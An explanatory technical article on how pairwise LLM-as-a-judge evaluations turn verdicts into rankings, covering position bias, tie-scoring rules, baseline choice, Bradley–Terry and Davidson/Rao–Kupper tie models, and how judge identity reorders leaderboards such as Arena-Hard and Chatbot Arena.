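# How tie handling, baseline choice and judge identity change pairwise win-rate rankings of language models

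## How pairwise verdicts become a ranking

Pairwise evaluation ranks language models on tasks that have no answer key, such as writing a travel post or explaining inflation to a child, where many different answers are acceptable. Two models answer the same prompt, and a judge decides which answer is better. The evaluator repeats this over many prompts and counts the wins. Human judging is slow and costly, so many benchmarks now use another language model as the judge. Developers use the resulting rankings to choose between models and to see whether a change in training has helped.

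### From two answers to a verdict

In *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena*, Zheng, Chiang and colleagues (2023) asked two models what happens when the US Federal Reserve buys bonds, then asked for three examples of how this affects daily life. LLaMA-13B, which had no training in conversation, repeated phrases about the money supply. Vicuna-13B, the same model after training on conversations, wrote a paragraph each on interest rates, inflation and employment. GPT-4 judged both conversations, criticised LLaMA's for repetition and chose Vicuna's. This choice, called a verdict, records a preference and does not guarantee that the preferred answer is correct. GPT-4 called Vicuna's answer accurate, even though Vicuna had written that interest rates rise when the central bank buys bonds, which is backwards.

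Verdicts take different forms. Zheng and colleagues let the judge pick either answer or declare a tie. Arena-Hard, a later benchmark, has five labels, from "A is much better" through a tie to "B is much better". The AlpacaEval benchmark uses the probability that the judge model assigns to each answer's label, so a verdict can be 0.7 of a win (Xu, Ruis and colleagues, 2025, *Investigating Non-Transitivity in LLM-as-a-Judge*).

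Judges also tend to favour an answer because of where it appears in the prompt. To counter this position bias, many evaluators ask the judge twice, swapping the answers the second time. When the two verdicts conflict, Zheng and colleagues record a tie, while Arena-Hard keeps both verdicts, which offset each other.

How often a model judge agrees with humans also depends on how ties are handled. On the first turn of MT-Bench, the question set that Zheng and colleagues built, GPT-4 agreed with human experts on 85% of votes when they left ties out, and on 66% when they counted ties and treated conflicting verdicts as ties. Two humans agreed with each other on 81% and 63% of votes, respectively.

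### From verdicts to a win rate

Ranking more than two systems requires choosing which pairs to compare. A round robin compares every system with every other, which for n systems means n(n − 1)/2 pairs. The alternative, which takes far fewer comparisons, is to compare all the other systems with one fixed system, the baseline. In *Mediocrity is the key for LLM as a Judge Anchor Selection*, Don-Yehiya, Yehudai and colleagues (2026) needed 173,250 comparisons per judge for a round robin of 22 models on 750 prompts, against about 16,500 for a single baseline.

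A system's win rate is the share of prompts it wins, under some stated rule for ties. The half-credit rule gives each side half a win:

win rate = (wins + ½ × ties) / prompts

A system with 240 wins, 60 ties and 200 losses on 500 prompts scores 54% if each tie counts as half a win. Counting only wins would lower the score to 48%, below the halfway mark.

Arena-Hard also departs from a plain count by weighting preferences by their strength. *Behind Aggregate Scores* (Yorke, 2026) reports that a strong preference counts as three wins, a slight one as one win and a tie as half a win. A system with two strong wins, three slight wins and five slight losses has won half of its ten comparisons, but its weighted tally is 9 to 5, so it scores 64%. An Arena-Hard score is therefore not strictly the share of prompts won. The benchmark's developers wanted large losses to count more than small ones, and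 *From Live Data to High-Quality Benchmarks* (Li, Chiang and colleagues, 2024) reports that this helps to separate models.

### From win rates to strengths

Sorting systems by win rate already yields a ranking. Many leaderboards add a statistical step, the Bradley–Terry model, which gives each system i one number, its strength s_i, and derives the chance that one system beats another from the difference:

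P(i beats j) = e^(s_i) / (e^(s_i) + e^(s_j)) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(s_i − s_j)))

Fitting the model means finding the strengths that make the observed verdicts most probable. Only differences between strengths affect the predictions, so the baseline's strength can be set to zero. If system A beats the baseline on 70% of prompts and system B beats it on 60%, their strengths are ln(0.7/0.3) = 0.85 and ln(0.6/0.4) = 0.41. From the difference of 0.44, the formula predicts that A would beat B on 61% of prompts, although no judge has compared the two. Leaderboards often rescale strengths to the Elo ratings used in chess. *Elo Uncovered* (Boubdir, Kim and colleagues, 2023) explains that a gap of 400 Elo points means odds of ten to one, so A leads B by 77 points.

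The 61% figure holds only if a single scale of strength fits the judge's preferences. If a judge prefers A to B, B to C and C to A, no set of strengths can reproduce all three results. Preferences that don't fit a single ordering or scale are called non-transitive.

When every system meets only the baseline, the Bradley-Terry model ranks systems in the same order as their raw win rates, because each system's strength then depends only on its own record. The model matters in a round robin, and matters more on an open platform where systems meet different opponents in unequal numbers. Arena-Hard fits the model anyway and converts the strengths back into win rates against the baseline, so the baseline scores exactly 50.0 on its leaderboard, with no margin of error.

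### Default choices in five evaluations

The table below lists the default settings of five widely used evaluations. The MT-Bench entry follows Zheng and colleagues, as does the basic design of Chatbot Arena, a website where visitors compare two unnamed models. LMSYS (2024), the group behind the site, later added an adjustment for length and formatting. The Arena-Hard v0.1 entry follows Li, Chiang and colleagues (2024), *From Crowdsourced Data to High-Quality Benchmarks*. For v2.0, the prompt counts come from Don-Yehiya and colleagues, and the other settings come from Yorke, who worked from a fixed version of the project's code. *Pinned and Still Unstable* (Ayyagari, 2026) gives the prompts and baseline for AlpacaEval 2, and the default judge comes from the project's README, as copied by the software catalogue Ecosyste.ms.

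| Evaluation | Prompts | Baseline | Judge | Order rule | Tie rule | Length or style adjustment |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MT-Bench (2023) | 80 two-turn questions | None; all pairs of models | GPT-4 | Both orders; a win requires both | Conflicting verdicts become a tie; win rates with or without ties | None |
| AlpacaEval 2 | 805 | GPT-4 Turbo (gpt-4-1106-preview) | GPT-4 Turbo | One verdict, random order | No tie label; the judge's probability is a fractional win | Length-controlled win rate beside the raw one |
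| Arena-Hard v0.1 (2024) | 500 | GPT-4-0314 | GPT-4 Turbo (gpt-4-1106-preview) | Both orders; both verdicts count | Tie is one of five labels; strong verdicts weigh more | Optional, for length and markdown |
| Arena-Hard v2.0 | 500 hard, 250 creative writing | o3-mini (hard prompts) | Gemini 2.5 or GPT-4.1 | Both orders; both verdicts count | Tie = half a win; slight preference = one; strong = three | On in the official configuration |
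| Chatbot Arena (2023; adjustment from August 2024) | Visitors' own | None | Human visitors | Side by side, names hidden until the vote | Visitors may declare a tie | Optional, for length and markdown |

MT-Bench's best-known figure is an average score over 160 turns rather than a win rate, with GPT-4 grading each answer alone on a ten-point scale. In AlpacaEval 2, GPT-4 Turbo is both the judge and the baseline, so it compares each system's answer with one of its own. The Arena-Hard v2.0 documentation names Gemini 2.5 as the official judge, but the code that Yorke ran defaults to GPT-4.1. Two teams could therefore both report an Arena-Hard v2.0 score in good faith and have used different judges.

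### Comparing two rankings

Kendall's τ measures how well two rankings agree. It goes through every pair of systems and checks whether both rankings put the same one ahead:

τ = (pairs in the same order − pairs in opposite order) / all pairs

Kendall's τ is 1 for identical rankings and −1 for fully reversed ones. Without tied ranks, the share of pairs in opposite order is (1 − τ)/2. Nine systems form 36 pairs, so τ = 0.667 means that 30 pairs agree and six do not. Those six reversals could come from one system falling from first place to seventh, or from the bottom four systems appearing in reverse order. τ is the same in both cases, although the second would matter much less to anyone choosing the best model.

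Converting τ into a count of pairs ordered differently is useful because correlations can make rankings look more alike than they are. Li and colleagues compared Arena-Hard v0.1 with Chatbot Arena on 20 models and found a Spearman correlation (another measure of rank agreement) of 93.2% and a Kendall's τ of 0.80. Twenty models make 190 pairs, so the benchmark ranking and the human voters' ranking ordered 19 pairs differently. Ayyagari found values of τ between 0.42 and 0.64 when different judges ranked ten models on Arena-Hard prompts, which means that 8 to 13 of the 45 pairs were ordered differently.

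### How precise a win rate is

A benchmark contains a limited sample of the prompts it might have contained, and another sample would have given a somewhat different win rate. Boubdir and colleagues treat comparisons as independent trials with a fixed chance p of winning, which makes the number of wins follow a binomial distribution. The standard error of a win rate over N prompts is then

√(p(1 − p)/N)

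For a win rate near 50%, the standard error on 500 prompts is 2.2 percentage points, so a 95% interval extends about 4.4 points either way. The standard error is 1.8 points on AlpacaEval's 805 prompts and 5.6 points on 80 prompts. Counting each tie as half a win reduces it slightly, to 2.0 points if a fifth of 500 prompts end in a tie.

Judging each prompt in both orders doubles the number of verdicts but not the number of prompts, and both verdicts concern the same pair of answers. For Claude 3 Haiku, at 41.5%, the Arena-Hard leaderboard gives a 95% interval of about 2.5 points on each side, while the formula for 500 prompts gives 4.3. The doubled verdicts may explain part of this difference, because Li and colleagues computed their intervals by repeatedly resampling comparisons, which can treat the two orders of one prompt as separate evidence.

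The gap between two systems is less certain than either score. If their results were independent, the standard error of the gap would be 3.2 points; it is smaller when both systems do well on the same prompts. Don-Yehiya and colleagues consider a case where one system is better on 55% of the prompts where the two systems' results differ. An evaluator needs 617 prompts with differing results for an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% level in a one-sided test. If the system is better on 60%, the evaluator needs 153.

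Changing the tie rule on existing verdicts shifts the score by an exact amount, with no sampling error for those prompts. Comparing that shift with the 2.2 points still shows whether the rule change moved the score more than a new sample of prompts might have.

### Scores, verdicts and ranks

A change in the evaluation can move a system's score, the verdicts on single prompts, or the order of the systems. These need not move together. Li and colleagues scored nine models on Arena-Hard v0.1 with GPT-4 Turbo as judge and again with Claude 3 Opus:

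| Model | Score, GPT-4 Turbo judge | Rank | Score, Claude 3 Opus judge | Rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4-0125-preview | 78.0 | 1 | 76.3 | 1 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 60.4 | 2 | 71.8 | 2 |
| Claude 3 Sonnet | 46.8 | 3 | 63.6 | 3 |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 41.5 | 4 | 56.1 | 4 |
| GPT-4-0613 | 37.9 | 5 | 30.6 | 9 |
| GPT-3.5-Turbo-0613 | 24.8 | 6 | 34.7 | 8 |
| Mixtral | 23.4 | 7 | 34.8 | 7 |
| Yi-34B-Chat | 23.1 | 8 | 46.6 | 5 |
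| Starling-LM-7B-beta | 23.0 | 9 | 45.0 | 6 |

(The original labels the Mixtral row 8x22B, but 23.4 is the score of the smaller 8x7B model on the main leaderboard, so the label is probably a slip.)

Claude 3 Sonnet gained 16.8 points and stayed third. GPT-4-0613 lost 7.3 points and fell from fifth to last. Nine of the 36 pairs changed order (τ = 0.5), all among the bottom five models. Five of these reversals deserve little weight because they are among four models that were within 1.8 points of one another under the GPT-4 Turbo judge, less than one standard error. The other four involve GPT-4-0613, which went from at least 13 points ahead of those models to at least 4 behind. Sampling noise is unlikely to explain that change. The two judges' individual verdicts were within one step of each other on the five-label scale 80% of the time.

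Many verdicts can also change while the average score hardly moves. Yorke had GPT-4.1 compare the same answers from GPT-4.1 mini and o3-mini on the 500 hard prompts of Arena-Hard v2.0, then repeated the run with nothing altered. The outcome changed on 105 prompts, 56 towards GPT-4.1 mini and 49 towards o3-mini. These changes mostly cancelled, so the average score rose only from 52.8 to 54.0. GPT-4.1 mini's rank was less steady, because several of its neighbours on the leaderboard were within about two points of one another. Under Arena-Hard's own scoring, three such runs placed it 11th, 7th and 11th among 28 models.

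## Which answer is shown first: the two-order rule of MT-Bench

A judge that weighed only the content of two answers would prefer the same one in either order. Zheng and colleagues give an example in which GPT-4 instead preferred whichever answer came first. GPT-3.5 and Vicuna-13B had each listed seven points of business etiquette in Japan. GPT-4 called GPT-3.5's list more detailed and wider in range when it came first, but gave much the same reasons for preferring Vicuna's after the order was swapped.

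### The swap experiment

Zheng and colleagues measured this bias on pairs of answers meant to be similar in quality. GPT-3.5 answered each of the 80 opening questions of MT-Bench twice, at a temperature of 0.7, which lets the wording vary between runs. Three judges then compared each pair in both orders.

| Judge | Same result in both orders | Favoured the first answer | Favoured the second answer | Unusable output |
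|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude-v1 | 23.8% | 75.0% | 0.0% | 1.2% |
| GPT-3.5 | 46.2% | 50.0% | 1.2% | 2.5% |
| GPT-4 | 65.0% | 30.0% | 5.0% | 0.0% |

The test was deliberately hard, since even people could not always tell the answers apart. But the judges could have declared a tie, and the prompt included an instruction not to let the order influence them. A shorter prompt, without this instruction or the request for an explanation, lowered GPT-4's consistency only to 62.5%. Part of Claude-v1's bias came from the label "Assistant A" rather than the position. Renaming the assistants raised its consistency to 56.2%, and its remaining conflicts then mostly favoured the second answer. Adding three worked judgments to the prompt raised GPT-4's consistency to 77.5%. GPT-3.5 also became more consistent, but it switched from favouring the first answer to favouring the second.

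The bias also depended on what the judge was comparing. GPT-4 gave the same result in both orders on 67.5% of questions when comparing GPT-3.5 with Claude-v1, and on 98.8% when comparing GPT-3.5 with the much weaker LLaMA-13B. By subject, its consistency ranged from 36% in the humanities to 86% in maths and coding. The judges always declared a tie between two identical answers, so testing them only on such pairs would have missed the bias.

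Zheng and colleagues' two-order rule, which records a tie unless one system wins in both orders, is still in use. *Retrieval Augmented Generation Compositionality* (2026) applies it with GPT-5.1 as judge. *Dynamic Commonsense Coordination for Empathetic Response Generation* (2026) specifies that a win in one order and a tie in the other count as a tie. Yorke, by contrast, counted a slight preference in one order and a tie in the other as a win.

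### Position bias in later judges

A verdict that changes after a swap could reflect only the random variation that appears when a judge repeats the same comparison. *Judging the Judges* (Shi, Ma and colleagues, 2024) tested this with 15 judges on MT-Bench and on DevBench, a software development benchmark. On MT-Bench, GPT-4o gave the same verdict almost every time it saw an identical prompt but kept its preference after a swap in only 76% of cases, a gap that random variation cannot explain. GPT-4 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet kept their preference most often on MT-Bench, in 82% of cases. These figures are not directly comparable with Zheng and colleagues' 65%, because the judges in *Judging the Judges* could not declare a tie and most of the answer pairs were less alike.

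Shi and colleagues also found that the bias varied with the judge, the systems compared and the type of task, but very little with prompt length. Consistency rose with the gap in quality between the answers. Claude 3 Haiku kept its preference in 57% of cases on MT-Bench but in only 23% on DevBench, where it strongly favoured the second answer.

Newer judges change their verdicts less often, at least on MT-Bench. Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026), in *Reliability without Validity*, measured how often a swap changed the verdict for 17 judges, on MT-Bench and on JudgeBench, whose items have objectively correct answers. The average was 10% on MT-Bench and 17% on JudgeBench. Seven of the judges show the range:

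| Judge | Released | Verdicts changed, MT-Bench | Verdicts changed, JudgeBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | February 2026 | 3.5% | 2.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 3.8% | 2.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | February 2026 | 4.1% | 8.5% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | December 2025 | 8.8% | 18.8% |
| GPT-5.4 | March 2026 | 11.4% | 10.5% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | March 2026 | 13.7% | 19.6% |
| Qwen 3 8B | April 2025 | 18.9% | 36.7% |

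Norman and colleagues switched off or limited the judges' built-in reasoning, so they might behave differently in ordinary use. The rates on MT-Bench are also low partly because it includes easy pairs, such as GPT-4 against LLaMA-13B. GPT-4o-mini changed 12.7% of its verdicts on MT-Bench and 38.0% on JudgeBench. On WP-Bench, a set of long answers, *Benchmarking LLM-as-a-Judge for Long-Form Output Evaluation* (2026) found that GPT-4o-mini picked the same position in both orders on 78.7% of pairs. *LLMAdBench* (2026) had eight judges compare answers that contained advertising. Swapping the answers produced inconsistent verdicts 31.4% of the time on average, and 24.4% of the time for the most consistent judge.

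The direction of a judge's position bias can reverse from one task to another, so an evaluator cannot measure the bias once and subtract it everywhere. Brocai and Becker (2026), in *Pair Difficulty Matters*, asked GPT-5.4-mini to compare school texts for ease of reading and student essays for quality. Among the pairs where swapping the order changed its verdict, it favoured the first text 97% of the time for the school texts and 3% for the essays.

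### Four procedures, one example

An evaluator can keep the order of the two answers fixed, draw it at random for each prompt, average the verdicts from both orders, or judge both orders and call conflicts a tie. Suppose system A gives the better answer on 60 of 100 prompts and system B on the other 40, but on a random fifth of the prompts the judge picks whichever answer comes first. On average, A has the better answer on 12 of those 20 prompts and B on 8. On the other 80, A wins 48 and B wins 32 in either order.

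| Procedure | Judge calls | Verdicts for A | A's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed order, A first | 100 | 68 wins, 32 losses | 68 |
| Fixed order, A second | 100 | 48 wins, 52 losses | 48 |
| Random order | 100 | 58 wins, 42 losses on average | 58 on average |
| Both orders, averaged | 200 | 116 wins, 84 losses | 58 |
| Both orders, conflicts become ties | 200 | 48 wins, 20 ties, 32 losses | 58 with half credit; 60 with ties dropped; 48 counting wins only |

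With a fixed order, A's score depends on whether its answers are shown first or second, which has nothing to do with their content. Norman and colleagues found an extreme case in RewardBench, a benchmark that pairs better answers with worse ones. The standard loading code put the better answer first on every item, so a judge that always picked the first answer would have scored 100%. They randomised the positions before running their tests.

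Statistics cannot repair a single fixed order afterwards, as Zhang, Meng and colleagues (2026), in *BayesJudge*, show with a small model. Let θ stand for the judge's preference for A's answer and β for its preference for the first position. The log-odds of a verdict for A rather than B are then

A first: 2θ + 2β

B first: 2θ − 2β

Judging a pair of answers in one order gives one equation with two unknowns, the preference between the answers and the position effect β, so either could explain a win. Judging the pair in both orders gives a second equation in which β has the opposite sign. Adding the two equations cancels β and leaves the preference.

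Averaging verdicts over the two orders still leaves a small bias. If an unbiased judge would pick A 60% of the time, and position adds or subtracts 1 from the log-odds, the judge picks A 80% of the time when A comes first and 36% when it comes second. The average is 58%, slightly closer to an even split than the unbiased 60%. Averaging the log-odds would recover 60%, but that requires the judge's probabilities, which many evaluations don't collect. Another approach, which *DIAL* (2026) traces to the 1970s, adds an order effect to the Bradley–Terry model and estimates it along with the systems' strengths.

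Random order gives the same average score as judging both orders and needs half as many judge calls per prompt, but the score then depends partly on chance. In the example, the number of position-decided prompts on which A comes first has a standard deviation of 2.2, so A's score has a standard deviation of 2.2 points. With 500 prompts, this falls to 1 point. Zheng and colleagues considered random order effective at a large scale, and *Democratic Preference Alignment via Sortition-Weighted RLHF* (2026) uses it, drawing a new order for every judge call.

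With 1,000 judge calls and plenty of prompts, random order can be more precise than judging each prompt in both orders. Under the example's assumptions, judging 1,000 prompts once gives a standard error of 1.6 points, compared with 2.0 points for judging 500 prompts in both orders. But most benchmarks have a fixed set of prompts, and judging each one in both orders removes the random variation from which answer is shown first.

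### From conflicts to ties

Under the two-order rule, the share of ties depends on the judge as well as on the answers. On JudgeBench, the rule would turn about 2% of items into ties with Gemini 3.1 Pro as judge and 37% with Qwen 3 8B. There is a similar difference in Zheng and colleagues' own data. On about 3,060 Chatbot Arena comparisons, GPT-4 and the human voter both picked a winner in 1,944 cases, while Claude and the human voter both did so in 1,475.

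The tie rule then determines how much those conflicts change A's score. In the example, A scores from 48 to 60 on the same 200 verdicts. Dropping ties gives the true 60, but only because the judge's position-driven verdicts fell on a random fifth of the prompts. In practice, such verdicts are more common when the two answers are close in quality. If the 20 affected prompts were instead close calls, of which A truly wins ten and B ten, A would have 50 wins, 20 ties and 30 losses. Half credit would then give the true 60, while dropping ties would give 62.5 and counting only wins would give 50.

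Whether half credit is fair therefore depends on what a conflict between the two orders means. Brocai and Becker read conflicts on close pairs as indecision, in which case recording a tie is reasonable. Their school-text results fit this reading, since GPT-5.4-mini kept its preference after the order was swapped on 66% of the closest quarter of pairs and 96% of the quarter furthest apart. *Tampered ML* (2026) provides a counterexample. Models chose between an original research proposal and a version with a planted flaw, and often chose correctly in only one of the two orders. When Claude Opus 4.6 did so, its stated reasons identified the flaw 92% of the time. Recording a tie would treat unequal proposals as equal and discard a sound judgment.

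### When order changes a ranking

A bias that affects every system equally moves scores without changing ranks. Suppose position decides a random share b of the prompts, and a system truly beats the baseline on a share w. Its score is then

- always first: w(1 − b) + b
- both orders, half credit for conflicts: w(1 − b) + b/2
- both orders, wins only: w(1 − b)

Each score rises with w, so if b is the same for all systems, the better system stays ahead under any of these procedures.

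In practice b differs from system to system, as it did when GPT-4 compared GPT-3.5 with Claude-v1 and with LLaMA-13B. *Debiasing as a Measurement Intervention* (2026) found that order affected some judges' verdicts when only one answer displayed citations, although the same judges always declared a tie between identical plain answers. A system that adds citations could therefore have a different b from one that doesn't.

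Such a difference can reverse the ranking of two systems. If a system C truly beats the baseline B on 55 prompts, with no conflicts between orders, then counting only wins gives C a score of 55 and system A from the example a score of 48, although A is stronger. Half credit keeps A ahead, 58 to 55, because it lowers A's score by b(w − ½), or 2 points, while counting only wins lowers it by bw, or 12. Half credit would still put A behind a system that truly wins 59 prompts without conflicts.

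Showing one system first more often than another can reverse the ranking of two close systems, even when b is the same for both. Suppose two systems each truly win 60% of prompts, and position decides a fifth of prompts in favor of the first answer. A system that comes first 60% of the time then scores 60%, and one that comes first 40% of the time scores 56%. The effect is largest when one system always comes first. *Large Language Models are not Fair Evaluators* (2023) reports that, with ChatGPT as judge, Vicuna-13B's win rate against ChatGPT was 2.5% when Vicuna's answers came first and 82.5% when they came second. With GPT-4 as judge and the weaker Alpaca-13B as opponent, Vicuna's win rate was 92.5% in either position.

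A ranking can still be accurate despite frequent conflicts if the evaluator balances the orders. In Brocai and Becker's test on 200 school texts, the small model Gemma-3-4B kept its preference after a swap on only 22% of pairs, against 78% for GPT-5.4-nano. Yet the two judges' rankings matched the teachers' about equally well, with correlations of 0.68 and 0.69, because Gemma's verdicts on texts far apart in difficulty were enough to sort most of the texts. It could not order those of middling difficulty. A leaderboard of leading models may consist largely of similarly close pairs, and Brocai and Becker acknowledge that consistency on close pairs matters more there.

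## How a tie is scored: draws in Chatbot Arena

Some ties come from the evaluation procedure, as when a judge's verdict changes after a swap, but people also choose to declare ties. Ameli, Zhuang and colleagues (2024) found that 20.4% of 1.37 million Chatbot Arena votes were ties in *A Statistical Framework for Ranking LLM-Based Chatbots*. Tang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) analysed three collections of battles in *Drawing Conclusions from Draws*, and roughly 30–40% of each collection were draws. With so many ties, a ranking can depend on how they are scored.

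### Four simple rules

Let W, T and L be a system's wins, ties and losses against a baseline on N prompts. Evaluators use four simple scores:

| Rule | Score | What a tie means |
|---|---|---|
| Wins only | W / N | A failure to beat the baseline |
| Half credit | (W + ½T) / N | Evidence that the two systems are equal |
| Ties dropped | W / (W + L) | No evidence about which system is better |
| Wins or ties | (W + T) / N | A success, because the system matched the baseline |

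A company that will switch models only for a clear improvement can reasonably count only wins as successes. A company that wants a cheaper model that is no worse than its current one can count ties as successes too. For the more general question of which model is stronger, ties can either count as half a win or be dropped.

Suppose a judge compares three systems with the same baseline on 100 prompts:

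| System | Wins / ties / losses | Wins only | Half credit | Ties dropped | Wins or ties |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Y | 58 / 4 / 38 | 58 | 60 | 60.4 | 62 |
| X | 40 / 38 / 22 | 40 | 59 | 64.5 | 78 |
| Z | 30 / 55 / 15 | 30 | 57.5 | 66.7 | 85 |

Y ranks first and Z last under wins only and under half credit, while the other two rules reverse the whole order. On 100 prompts, the gaps under half credit and with ties dropped are all well within sampling error. But more prompts would not remove the disagreement. With the same shares on 10,000 prompts, Y would lead Z by 2.5 points under half credit and trail it by 6.3 with ties dropped, and both gaps would exceed four standard errors.

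An exact copy of the baseline that tied on every prompt would score 0 if only wins counted, 50 if ties counted as half a win, and 100 if ties counted as wins. If ties were dropped, it would have no score.

Another variant counts a tie as a full win for each side. *A Bayesian Bradley-Terry model to compare multiple ML algorithms* (Wainer, 2022) describes both this and half credit, and uses half credit with fractions rounded up. In one of the paper's comparisons, on 20 datasets, a decision tree lost to LightGBM, a stronger algorithm, 17 times, tied three times and never won. The tree's win rate is 0% with ties dropped, 7.5% with half credit, 9.5% after Wainer's rounding and 13% if each tie is a win for both. Dropping ties is also a problem for the Bradley–Terry model here, because no finite gap in strength gives a 0% win rate.

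### Why a baseline can reverse the order

In a direct comparison between two systems, half credit and dropping ties always put the same one ahead. Under half credit, a system with W wins, L losses and T ties leads when W + ½T > L + ½T. The ties cancel, so it leads when W > L, just as it does when ties are dropped.

When two systems meet only a common baseline, the rules rank them by different quantities. Half credit uses the difference between wins and losses, which is 20 for Y, 18 for X and 15 for Z. Dropping ties uses the ratio of wins to losses, which is 1.53 for Y, 1.82 for X and 2 for Z. If t is the share of ties and d is the score with ties dropped, then

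half-credit score = ½ + (1 − t)(d − ½)

Ties therefore pull the half-credit score towards 50%. Z wins two-thirds of its decided prompts, 16.7 points above an even split, but only 45% of its prompts are decided, so its half-credit score is only 7.5 points above an even split. Y has a smaller lead on decided prompts, but ties reduce it by only 4%.

The two rules can rank a pair of systems in opposite orders only if both are on the same side of the baseline and their shares of ties differ. Compared with dropping ties, half credit lowers the score of a system that ties often if the system is above the baseline and raises it if the system is below. If Y's wins and losses were swapped, and Z's likewise, Z would lead Y by 42.5 to 40 under half credit but trail it by 33.3 to 39.6 with ties dropped.

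### Counting ties as successes

Machine translation researchers argued over the same choice more than a decade ago. At the annual Workshop on Statistical Machine Translation (WMT), human judges ranked several translations of a sentence and could give two of them the same rank. The workshop scored each system by how often judges ranked it better than or equal to another. In *A Grain of Salt for the WMT Manual Evaluation*, Bojar and colleagues (2011) objected that this rule rewards ties. A system whose translations resemble those of many competitors gets more ties, and so a higher score, without being any better. The workshop left ties out of its official score the following year.

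The win-or-tie rate is still used where the aim is to match a standard. In OpenAI's GDPval, human experts compare a model's work with that of an experienced professional, and the headline figure is the share of tasks on which the model wins or ties. A score of 50% does not necessarily mean that the model equals the professional. A model with 50 wins and 50 losses scores 50%, but so does one with 20 wins, 30 ties and 50 losses. If ties counted as half a win, the first model would score 50% and the second 35%.

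### Models with a tie parameter

Instead of fixing the value of a tie in advance, an evaluator can fit a model that predicts ties. Two extensions of the Bradley–Terry model do this with an extra parameter, ν, which controls how common ties are. Let π_i stand for e^(s_i), where s_i is system i's strength. In the Davidson model, published in 1970,

P(i beats j) = π_i / (π_i + π_j + ν√(π_i π_j))

P(i and j tie) = ν√(π_i π_j) / (π_i + π_j + ν√(π_i π_j))

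The odds of a win against a loss are π_i/π_j, just as in the Bradley–Terry model.

The Rao–Kupper model, from 1967, starts from the judge's limited ability to tell systems apart. The judge perceives the difference in strength with some random error and declares a tie when the perceived difference is smaller than a threshold, ln ν. This gives

P(i beats j) = π_i / (π_i + νπ_j)

P(i and j tie) = (ν² − 1)π_i π_j / ((π_i + νπ_j)(νπ_i + π_j))

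The Davidson model with ν = 0 and the Rao–Kupper model with ν = 1 both reduce to the Bradley–Terry model, which has no ties. Both models assume that ties become rarer as the gap in strength between two systems grows.

A threshold also explains verdicts that look inconsistent. A judge may call A and B a tie, and B and C a tie, yet prefer A to C, because two differences too small to notice can add up to a noticeable one. *Prompt Perturbation for Reliable LLM Evaluation over Comparison Graphs* (Huang, Sun and Yang, 2026) treats this pattern as a contradiction and discards the prompts with the most contradictions before ranking 20 models. Some of the discarded contradictions may occur simply because the judge can't detect small differences. The paper's default ranking uses half credit, with the Davidson model as a supplementary check.

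The order of X, Y and Z under a tie model depends on whether the three systems share one value of ν. With a shared ν, the best-fitting Davidson strengths relative to the baseline are 0.61 for Y, 0.54 for X and 0.45 for Z, the same order as half credit. This model predicts 32 or 33 ties for each system, although Y had 4 and Z had 55. If each system has its own ν, the model fits every count exactly and each strength becomes ln(W/L). The strengths are then 0.69 for Z, 0.60 for X and 0.42 for Y, the same order as dropping ties. The Rao–Kupper model produces the same two orders. To choose between a shared ν and separate ones, the evaluator has to decide whether some systems tie more readily than others for reasons unrelated to strength.

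### Do draws show that two models are equal?

Elo ratings treat a draw as half a win, as in chess. A model rated 100 points above its opponent has an expected score of 0.64, so a draw, which scores 0.5, lowers its rating and raises its opponent's. That adjustment makes sense if a draw is evidence that the two models are closer in ability than their ratings indicate. Tang and colleagues suspected that many draws instead reflect the query. If a visitor asks for the capital of France, a strong model and a weak one will probably both answer correctly.

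They tested this on 106,000 battles among 55 text models, 24,000 among 13 systems that search for information and 30,000 among 17 models that can interpret images. They went through each collection in chronological order, predicting each outcome from the current ratings before updating them. They used four rating systems: Elo, an online version of Bradley–Terry, and Glicko-2 and TrueSkill, which also track the uncertainty of each rating. They then repeated the test without updating the ratings after draws. They still had to predict draws, and did so whenever the two models' expected chances of winning were close enough.

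Ignoring draws improved accuracy in 11 of the 12 combinations of dataset and rating system. The average relative gain was 3.0% for Elo, 1.1% for Bradley–Terry, 0.7% for Glicko-2 and 0.5% for TrueSkill. Skipping the same number of updates at random made almost no difference, so the gain did not come just from making fewer updates. Tang and colleagues chose the cut-off for predicting a draw using ratings that included draws, which if anything favoured the usual method of counting them.

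The gains are small in absolute terms. On the image battles, Bradley–Terry predicted 47.0% of outcomes correctly with draws included and 47.5% with them left out. Accuracy on decided battles also had a median relative gain of 0.7%. That accuracy depends only on which model has the higher rating, so leaving out draws seems to have put the models in a slightly better order. However, the experiment measured prediction accuracy, not changes in rank, and it updated ratings after each battle, whereas many leaderboards fit all the votes together.

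Tang and colleagues had GPT-4.1 rate 3,000 queries from 0 to 5 for difficulty and subjectivity. Draws were 1.37 times as likely on queries rated 0 for difficulty as on other queries, and 1.35 times as likely on those rated 0 for subjectivity. The remaining ratings made no clear difference, except that the most subjective queries produced fewer draws. Tang and colleagues suggest that creative tasks provoke stronger preferences.

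Across all 106,000 text battles, draws were about equally common whether the two models had similar or quite different ratings. The exception was the tenth of battles with the largest rating gaps, where draws were slightly rarer, at 0.89 to 0.96 times the usual rate.

### How well tie models fit the votes

Ameli and colleagues instead used ties as evidence. They fitted 30 statistical models to Chatbot Arena votes on 129 language models. The statistical models included Bradley–Terry with each tie counted as half a win for both sides, Bradley–Terry with ties dropped, and the original Davidson and Rao–Kupper models.

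Rao–Kupper and Davidson both predicted ties poorly with a single tie parameter. The typical error in the number of ties for a pair of language models was 104 votes with Rao–Kupper and 110 with Davidson. The average pair had about 400 votes, although the error measure gives most weight to the pairs with the most votes. Ameli and colleagues then let the tie parameter differ from pair to pair, building it from up to 20 numbers for each language model. This reduced the error to 17 votes for both methods.

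Part of that improvement came from overfitting. On a tenth of the data held out from fitting, the Rao–Kupper error fell from 67 votes to 32 with ten numbers per language model, but was 66 with twenty. The paper's claim to reduce errors by two orders of magnitude refers to each language model's overall share of ties, not the ties in each pair. Predictions of individual votes improved only slightly, with the geometric mean probability given to the actual outcome rising from 36.4% in the original Rao–Kupper model to 36.6% in the version with twenty numbers.

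The original models fit poorly, which agrees with Tang and colleagues' finding that closeness in strength explains few draws. If ties depended mainly on the gap in strength, one parameter should have predicted them reasonably well.

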